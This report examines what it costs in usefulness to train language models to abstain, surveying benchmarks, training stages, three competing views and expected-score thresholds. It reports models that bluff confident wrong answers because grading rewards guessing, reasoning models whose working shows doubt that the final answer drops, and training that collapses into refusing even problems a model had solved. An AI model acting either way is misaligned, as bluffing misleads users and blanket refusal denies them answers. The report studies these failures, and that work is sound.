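# The usefulness cost of training language models to admit ignorance

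## What it means to train a model to admit ignorance

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It usually answers a question even if its training didn't supply the fact, and an invented answer tends to read as smoothly as a true one. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" or express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Many people expect this to make the model less useful. How much less useful it becomes depends on what counts as admitting ignorance and how one measures usefulness.

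*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, includes a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A model might confidently answer "24.8", which is right, or "28.0", which is wrong. It might also write "probably about 24.8, but check a table", or that it does not know. An engineer cannot tell from the text alone whether a confident answer is right, which is the main reason for wanting the other two kinds of response.

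### Abstention and its neighbours

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is likely to be wrong or because the question cannot be answered. It hedges when it gives an answer but expresses doubt about it in words or numbers. Abstaining and hedging should reduce usefulness by different amounts, because only a hedge leaves the user with an answer to work with.

A clarifying question also differs from an admission of ignorance, because the user has the missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for the weight adds one message to the conversation, and the model may then be able to answer in full. A safety refusal can look much like an abstention, but the model refuses for ethical reasons and may know the answer,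 as when it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent.

Studies often group different behaviors together as abstention, and they disagree about which ones count. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety refusals but count clarifying questions and sufficiently caveated answers. Two other benchmarks treat a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests robots on questions about their surroundings, counts "most likely red" as an answer, and *TRAPSBench* (2026) applies the same rule to physics questions about videos. A training method that only added caveats could therefore raise a model's abstention score on one benchmark and leave it unchanged on another.

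### Counting the outcomes

A model is calibrated when its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model could still answer every question, even at 10% confidence, so abstention also requires a cut-off below which the model declines to answer. In calibrated abstention, a good cut-off leads the model to abstain on the questions it would probably get wrong and answer the rest.

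Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. After training, it declines 30 of them.

| | Model answers | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have been right | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Would have been wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, is 70%. Selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct, is 55 out of 70, or 79%. Over-abstention means abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly, which happens here on 5 of 60 such questions. The other 25 abstentions each prevent a wrong answer.

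If the model instead picks its 30 abstentions at random, coverage is still 70%, but selective accuracy stays at 60%, and the user loses 18 right answers and avoids 12 wrong ones. The model says "I don't know" equally often in both cases, so counting those responses is not enough to tell the cases apart.

The top row is hard to measure in practice because nobody sees the answer a model would otherwise have given, unless researchers make it answer or compare it with an earlier version of itself. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by labelling some questions as unanswerable, and the formulas that Wen and colleagues collect rely on such labels. This approach measures something slightly different, since a model may learn to spot a word problem with a missing number and still invent heating values for coal coke.

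### Where training teaches abstention or removes it

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus. Wen and colleagues found no research on how this stage affects abstention. Deliberate efforts to teach the model to admit ignorance start after pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. To teach abstention, a developer can test the model and make "I don't know" the example response for questions it gets wrong or is unsure of. In their survey, Wen and colleagues attribute this method to Yang and colleagues (2023) and describe a related one, R-Tuning, from Zhang and colleagues (2024). The examples have to be chosen for each model, because models differ in what they know. Poorly matched examples can do harm, and the survey cites several studies in which fine-tuning on material the model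 had not seen in pretraining raised the risk of fabricated answers. Researchers also disagree about how well the learned abstention generalizes. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is independent of the task, while Feng and colleagues (2024) found that it struggled to carry over to new domains and models.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. The effect on abstention depends on which responses the comparisons favour. Comparisons that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer encourage abstention, but a reward model biased against stated doubt would train the language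 model to express less of it. Wen and colleagues also cite two groups who used DPO to correct over-abstention caused by supervised fine-tuning.

The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a maths problem or coding task, and a program checks the result, giving 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, and a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores higher on average, unless the scoring rule deducts points for errors. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces working from a model trained this way, in which the model goes through several doubtful ideas, writes that it will guess, and submits the guess as its answer.

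In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. The share of unanswerable word problems on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply fell from 30% before training to 8% after it. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for abstaining on those, the share rose to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, which the training didn't include, it reached 99%. That last result is hard to interpret because all of the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had simply stopped answering factual questions would have scored just as well.

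Training can produce this kind of blanket abstention. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model trained on grade-school maths with a light penalty for errors abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With a penalty sixteen times larger, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had earlier solved in all eight attempts. Arora and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they gave a fixed partial reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward of this kind controlled abstention better, particularly in larger models, so the method can cause collapse but doesn't always do so.

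### What ordinary training produces

Most developers have used these stages for other aims, chiefly helpfulness and correct answers. AbstentionBench is the broadest test of how that affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which lack details, rest on false premises, have no known answer yet, or depend on opinion or recent events. They tested 20 models and measured abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A small language model labelled the responses, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a test sample.

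Model size barely affected recall. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.68 with 405 billion. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered recall considerably. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 in one pair and from 0.71 to 0.43 in the other. Kirichenko and colleagues report this as a 24% average drop, but it is 24 percentage points, or roughly a third of the chat models' recall. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose by three points in one pair and five in the other. The reasoning text often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

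Both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions from other models, so reinforcement learning can't directly account for all of this. Tülu 3 is an open model family whose developers released a copy after each training stage, so the effect of each stage can be examined more directly.

| Stage completed | Recall, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
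|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The last stage lowered abstention by one or two points, far less than 24. Preference training raised it by ten points in both model sizes, although it might seem the stage most likely to penalize doubt. But the benchmark counts caveated answers as abstentions, and preference training may have taught the models to add caveats more than to decline to answer. The averages also hide a sharp drop in the 8B model's abstention on questions with missing context during supervised fine-tuning. After all the stages, the larger model still answered a third of the questions it should have declined, and the smaller one answered about half. Over-abstention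 was rare on most of the datasets.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work finds the same weakness in newer reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions from six model families and again found the reasoning versions markedly worse at abstaining relative to answering. They also did worse than human volunteers, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The models already seem largely able to recognise when information is missing, since their reasoning identified the gap within about the first quarter of its length and then continued. Rewarding them for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that reliable abstention did not steadily improve with model size or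 with more reinforcement learning.

The newest commercial models differ so much in how often they abstain that "ordinary training" no longer describes one outcome. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an explicit option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and its ChatGPT Astra 63%; three Claude models fell between 36% and 49%. The published scores imply that, per 100 such questions, Sol gave about 58 right answers and 42 wrong ones, while Astra gave about 34 right answers, 3 wrong ones and 63 abstentions. If Astra could have answered as many correctly as Sol did, abstaining lost it about 24 right answers and prevented nearly all the wrong ones.

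Wilcox and colleagues then removed the correct answer from the options, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Abstention rose by only five points on average, and by eleven for Astra. So the models differ widely in how readily they abstain, but rather little in how well they detect that no option is correct. No expert in the field checked the questions, and picking "I abstain" from a list is easier than abstaining without being offered the option.

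A live ranking gives similar evidence about readiness. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test with the coal coke question, tracks the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. In late 2025 Jackson and colleagues measured 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. The lowest figure in late 2026 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The question set has changed in between, and a model that never answered would score a perfect 0%, but such a large drop suggests that developers can train out frequent bluffing.

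### Three yardsticks for usefulness

Claims about the cost of abstention rest on three kinds of measurement, which can disagree about the same response.

Star ratings, thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side votes measure user satisfaction. Most are immediate ratings, which users give before learning whether the response was right. These ratings reflect real differences in tone, effort saved and the irritation of getting no answer, but they don't reflect errors that nobody has discovered yet. The engineer may well rate "28.0" above "I don't know" at first and feel differently once the furnace calculation fails.

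Task completion measures what the user achieved, such as a correct decision or a working program. It catches confident errors that a rating misses, but it usually doesn't distinguish between ways of failing. In the 100-question example, completed tasks fall from 60 to 55, and the score doesn't show the 25 avoided errors. Arora and colleagues criticize success rates in general for this, and point out that someone still has to check the proof or review the code when a model guesses. A completion score also omits that work unless the researchers time the user.

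Reward-model score is the easiest of the three to collect, since a computer can produce it for millions of responses during training, including responses no user has seen. It measures how closely a response resembles those that human raters preferred, so it is a prediction of an immediate rating. Like that rating, it does not reflect undiscovered errors, and the reward model adds mistakes of its own. The score can shape a model more directly than the other two measures because RLHF adjusts the model to raise it.

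## Three views on what it costs

People who disagree about how much usefulness a model loses by admitting ignorance often measure usefulness differently. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argues that customers would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his co-authors argue that the tests make an honest model look worse than it is. Gal Yona of Google Research and two colleagues argue that abstaining does make a model less useful, but that how much less depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For short, these are the commercial, grading and conditional views.

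### The commercial view

Xing published his argument in September 2025 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He was responding to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who propose that tests should deduct points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". His premises, as they appear in Live Science's reprint of *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, are these:

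1. Language models will always produce some false statements, even if their training data contain none, because they cannot always tell valid statements from invalid ones.
2. A model that answered only when it was confident enough would invent less, but it would often say "I don't know". Xing suggests 30% of queries and calls that conservative.
3. Users are accustomed to confident answers to almost any question, and they would quickly leave a chatbot that withheld them so often.
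4. Estimating uncertainty takes much more computation, because the model has to evaluate several possible responses. With millions of queries a day, running costs would rise sharply.
5. Consumer products dominate AI development, so companies have commercial reasons to keep models that answer quickly and overconfidently.

Xing limits the argument to consumer products. In supply chains, financial trading and medical diagnosis, he expects errors to cost more than the extra computation, so companies there would pay for a more careful model. He was blunter about ChatGPT, telling *Science* that fixing hallucinations "would kill the product" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*). He discussed the subject again in February 2026 on the University of Sheffield's podcast *Artificial Unintelligence*.

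Xing's evidence that users would leave is one observation from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. People engage less with the system when it flags a measurement as uncertain than when it displays a confident reading, even if the confident reading later proves wrong. He gives no figures. People may also be right to pay less attention to a reading marked as unreliable, and doing so doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped using the monitor.

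### Where the 30% comes from

Xing says he based the 30% on the OpenAI paper's analysis of factual uncertainty in training data. The closest passage in that paper is about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues start with a simpler task than writing, sorting a half-and-half mix of valid and invalid statements. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on the sorting task, minus two correction terms, which are small for birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The doubling comes from the half-and-half mix. Xing attributes it to mistakes that accumulate as the model predicts one word after another, but the proof doesn't depend on next-word prediction.

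Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. The researchers estimate how often a model will face an unseen birthday using an idea from Alan Turing. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If |S| facts of this kind appear exactly once among N training examples, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about |S|/N. For example, the researchers say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

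This does not support a figure of 30% for real user queries. The 20% is hypothetical, and Xing doesn't explain how he got from there to 30%. It describes pretrained models, before later training has taught them to abstain. It also covers only facts without a pattern, while people also ask chatbots to edit letters and fix code. Even among factual questions, the rate depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper in *Nature*, that models rarely get country capitals wrong. The error rate also doesn't determine the abstention rate, because a model that would get 20% of questions wrong might decline 5% of them or 50%, depending on its cut-off and on how well it recognises its own errors.

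Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* restates the estimate more firmly, as roughly one-third of the time, and attributes it to data in the article, which contains no such data. There is a measured abstention rate above 30%, but it comes from a test. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on 52% of the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. One of them asks for the years of Santa Anna's vice-presidency. The questions are probably much harder than most of what users ask, since an older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 75% wrong.

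Xing's argument could hold even if a chatbot admitted ignorance on far fewer queries, such as 5%. Users notice a missing answer at once but may never discover a wrong one, so the chatbot could still lose customers to a rival that guessed. The story excerpted on Slashdot includes the same concern, that users would look elsewhere. At that rate, though, the argument depends entirely on how users react, and the air-quality monitor is weak evidence of that.

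The premise about computation is true of some methods. For example, estimating uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers multiplies the computation needed. A model that has learned to abstain can do so in a single short response. OpenAI also states that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply abstain. But OpenAI's claim is about how hard it is for a model to identify its limits, and Xing is more concerned with the running costs of a large service.

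### The grading view

Kalai and his co-authors agree that pretrained models will make things up, but they deny that finished models have to, since a model can decline to answer. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, says that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Their argument about grading is meant to explain why it hasn't:

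1. Pretraining leaves a model unable to answer some questions correctly. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" to those.
2. Most influential tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response.
3. Guessing therefore pays, as it does in reinforcement learning on checkable answers.
4. Developers use test scores to choose their data, their training methods and the models they release.
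5. Development therefore favours models that guess. A method that prevents false answers looks like a step backwards if it also lowers accuracy.
6. Extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh all the others. The main tests should state in their instructions how much an error costs, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and abstain when it isn't.

For the second premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten mark responses as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

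The exception, WildBench, is also the closest to everyday use. It uses a language model to grade responses to real user conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the rubric, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

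The survey is small, and the researchers picked leaderboards for their influence. They acknowledge that HELM contains other tests that allow "I don't know", including a test of social bias on which it is often the correct answer. The survey is still good evidence that the leading tests of 2025 rewarded guessing, but weaker evidence that they caused models to guess. Google and OpenAI published scores on many of them, but that doesn't show how much the scores influenced training.

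The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues contains very little about what users want. They write that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect the harm it does, but call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. In the 2026 version, they describe the usefulness of a response as "context specific and subjective" and concede that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask something. They do not test in either version whether users would rather have a guess or an abstention. Without that evidence, WildBench is hard to interpret. If its rubric does not match what people want, it is another badly designed test, but if it does, Xing is right that the demand for guesses comes from customers.

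The 2026 paper does include an experiment with four commercial models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results as shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about one percentage point.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
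|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised all their scores when a point was deducted for each error. So the scoring rule alone can determine whether a developer would adopt the method, as the grading view holds.

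The researchers then told the models how they would score the answers. When the instructions were to guess because errors carried no penalty, the version with the check was one or two points more accurate than the version without it. But the models then used their second attempt to pick the better of two answers, and no longer abstained. The result suggests that models can switch between caution and guessing on request. But when the models did abstain, they gave between 3 and 13 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, and users would go without those answers under any scoring rule.

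### The conditional view

These lost answers are the main concern of Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration is not enough for good abstention. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers to withhold.
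2. Choosing well takes discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Current models discriminate only moderately well, and perfect separation may be impossible.
3. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure will therefore withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax".
4. A hedge avoids the loss, because the user still receives the answer, with a warning attached.
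5. The warning helps only if it reflects the model's doubt about that particular answer. A model that hedges everything equally gives the user no information.

Yona and colleagues estimate the loss using AUROC, a measure of discrimination. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies they reviewed, values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. Per 100 questions, it gave up about 39 right answers to prevent roughly 20 wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model loses about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when AUROC is 0.95 or more.

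The 52% is a result for one simulated model and a strict target, and some of the AUROC values come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old. The four models in the *Nature* experiment had a much better trade-off. GPT-5, for example, lost about 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 30 wrong ones. It started with more errors than the simulated model, and its error rate stayed well above 5%. The first abstentions lose few right answers because they replace the model's least confident answers, and each further cut in errors loses more right answers than the last.

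Hedging has its own difficulties. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. This removes the tradeoff by definition, but a user can still overlook the hedge and act on the wrong answer. Under their approach, "I am confident" would mean only that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which can be true of a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues accept that such errors would remain and that current models are poor at expressing uncertainty.

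The cost also depends on how an error would affect the user, and people who hold the other views accept this. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity. Xing relies on a similar distinction when he exempts trading and diagnosis.

### Where the views part

The three views differ mainly on four questions. Neither Xing nor Kalai and his co-authors address all four, so some predictions in the table extend their arguments.

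| Question | Commercial view | Grading view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| If reward models mark down stated doubt, does this reflect people's wishes or a surface bias? | People's wishes. Raters want confident answers, as customers do. | A bias in the scoring, which better instructions to raters would largely remove. | Some of each. People dislike vague or needless hedges, but reward models also mark down justified doubt. |
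| Do low ratings for abstentions mean that users are worse off? | Not necessarily, but dissatisfied users leave anyway. | No. Raters who can't see the errors reward guessing, just as the tests do. | Yes if the model withheld a right answer or an error would have been harmless; no if an error would have been costly. |
| Does training a model to abstain lose right answers? | Yes. The model answers far fewer queries, including some it would have got right. | Few that the model really knew. Most of the lost points were lucky guesses. | Yes, and more so if the model discriminates poorly or the error target is strict. Hedging loses fewer. |
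| Do live products show a loss? | Yes, in consumer chatbots, as users move to rivals. Specialist products can absorb the cost. | Accuracy scores fall, but use of the product need not. | Products lose users if abstentions are frequent or misplaced, and gain them if errors are expensive. |

Xing's position on the second question affects what evidence could refute him. In his air-quality example, people preferred confident readings that were wrong, so his argument requires only that abstention drives users away, whether or not it harms them. Evidence that people make better decisions with an honest model would not refute it, but a consumer chatbot that abstained often and kept its users would be strong evidence against it. The grading view would be most vulnerable if people still preferred a guess after learning how often the guesses were wrong, because new scoring rules would then push models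 away from what users want.

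## How to calculate whether "I don't know" beats a guess

People on all three sides agree that abstaining makes more sense when an error would do a lot of harm. A short calculation shows how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it is worth more than abstaining.

1. Award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deduct c points for a wrong answer.
2. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) points on average.
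3. Answering beats abstaining if this average is above 0, which happens when p is greater than c/(1 + c).
4. Call that threshold t. Solving for c gives c = t/(1 − t), the penalty at which answering pays only above t.

A confidence threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.75 to 3 points and 0.9 to 9 points. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about the heating value of coal coke. With a 1-point penalty, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a 3-point penalty, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, which is worse than the 0 points for abstaining, so the model should abstain. Most tests have no penalty, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is worthwhile.

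Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow (1970) with showing that a threshold of this kind is the best rule for a system that may reject cases. The rule works only if the model estimates p accurately. Under a 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% confident but right only half the time would answer, and would lose an average of one point per question.

### When abstaining and checking cost something too

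The basic rule scores an abstention as zero, but a user who gets no answer has lost time and may be annoyed. If the penalty for each abstention is a, the model should answer when p is greater than (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and a = 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Once the penalty for abstaining reaches the penalty for an error, the model should always guess.

The threshold can also rise when the user can find the answer elsewhere. An engineer who is told "I don't know" may look up the right figure in a table, which is worth 1 point minus the effort of looking. If we count that effort as 0.4 points, abstaining is worth 0.6, and the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

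Users may check an answer before they rely on it. If each check subtracts k points and reduces the average penalty for a wrong answer from c to c′, the threshold becomes (c′ + k − a)/(1 + c′). Every row of the table starts from a penalty of 3 points.

| Situation | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|
| No other costs | 75% |
| Abstaining costs 0.4 | 65% |
| Checking costs 0.2 and catches half of all errors | 68% |
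| Checking costs 0.2 and catches every error | 20% |
| After an abstention, the user finds the right answer elsewhere for 0.4 | 90% |

A guess is more useful when it is easy to check reliably, as when a programmer can run a set of tests in seconds. It is less useful to the engineer, because checking the heating value means opening the same table that would have supplied it. The code editor Cursor uses a similar calculation to reward its autocomplete model, so that the model learns when to suggest nothing.

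### A worked comparison

Nobody has a reliable figure for c, the penalty for a wrong answer, in everyday use. We can still compare two models by finding the value of c at which they tie, then asking whether real errors are worse than that. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as answering as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. The two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on this test differ greatly in how far they meet each aim.

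| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26c and o4-mini scores 24 − 75c. The abstaining model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher when 49c is greater than 2, which means the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points, or one twenty-fifth of the value of a right answer. The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06.

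A penalty of a points for each abstention raises the break-even penalty for an error to (2 + 51a)/49, because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on 51 more questions than o4-mini. For gpt-5-thinking-mini to score higher, the error penalty must exceed 0.14 points if a is 0.1, 0.30 if a is 0.25, and 0.56 if a is 0.5. So o4-mini scores higher only if a wrong answer does the user hardly more harm than no answer, which could be true of a pub quiz but not of a furnace calculation.

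The result doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, since the two models differ in other ways and may not know the same facts. The questions are also so hard that neither model does well. If the penalty for an error is more than 0.85 points, a program that declined every question would outscore both models, provided that abstaining carries no penalty.

For any pair of models, the break-even cost is the number of right answers lost plus *a* times the number of extra abstentions, all divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. The next table applies this formula to the SimpleQA pair and three comparisons from earlier in the report, with all counts per 100 questions.

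| Comparison | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even if abstaining is free | Break-even if abstaining costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini against o4-mini, SimpleQA | 2 | 49 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 with and without comparing two answers, SimpleQA | 7 | 30 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT Astra against ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Arctic science | 24 | 39 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| Yona and colleagues' simulated model, cutting errors to 5% | 39 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

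If abstaining carries no penalty, the break-even cost in the last row is about fifty times that in the first. The SimpleQA pair alone suggests that abstaining has almost no downside, while the simulation alone suggests that it is worthwhile only when errors are serious.

### Current models on a test that penalizes errors

AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model gains by answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Scores range from −100 to 100. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that declined all 6,000 questions would have come fourth.

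The current version has 3,000 questions, and scores have risen even though Artificial Analysis removed many of the easy ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in autumn 2026 with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and has the highest accuracy. The shares below follow from Artificial Analysis's published figures and don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
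|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers and about 17 more incorrect ones than the other model. It is better if the penalty for an error is below about 0.54 points, and worse above that. If abstaining loses 0.25 points, the break-even penalty rises to about 0.93. Both models are far better than anything available a year earlier, but the choice between them still depends on the penalty for an error.

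Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, with wrong answers making up 4% of its non-correct responses. Its overall score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

One prominent ranking now penalizes errors, as Kalai and his co-authors wanted. In Artificial Analysis' overall index of model intelligence, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding wrong answers for another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its index by guessing instead of abstaining only if the guess had at least a 58% chance of being right.

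### Whether models follow a stated rule

Stating the penalty in a test's instructions, as Kalai and his co-authors propose, helps only if models act on it. Moon, an independent researcher, tested whether small open models do, using four with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He tested each after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and as released. He instructed the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below the threshold t, and told them that an abstention would earn t times as much as a right answer. This is the earlier scoring rule on a different scale, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error.

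Moon also tried adding a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the twelve versions abstained on average across 500 factual questions.

| Instructions | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

If the models had followed the rule, abstention would have risen with the threshold, but it fell slightly. The added line had a much larger effect, and with it the models abstained so often that their rates had little room to rise. However, four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions did have room, and their rates changed by at most 3.4 points. One version was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, declining to answer at one threshold and answering at a higher one. At a threshold of 0.75 without the added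 line, all twelve versions scored worse than a program that always abstained.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed a model its own answer with a stated probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Two larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, yet raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

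Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and his co-authors' study abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than a program that always abstained.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the added line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. The method did poorly when the test questions came from a different set, with more obscure subjects, than the questions with known answers. In that case, it scored worse at t = 0.75 than always abstaining.

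Training on thresholds gave fragile results. Moon fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 93% when asked to keep the reply to a few words. After training on four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same request still made it answer nearly everything.

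Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used only prompts. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, and gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess.

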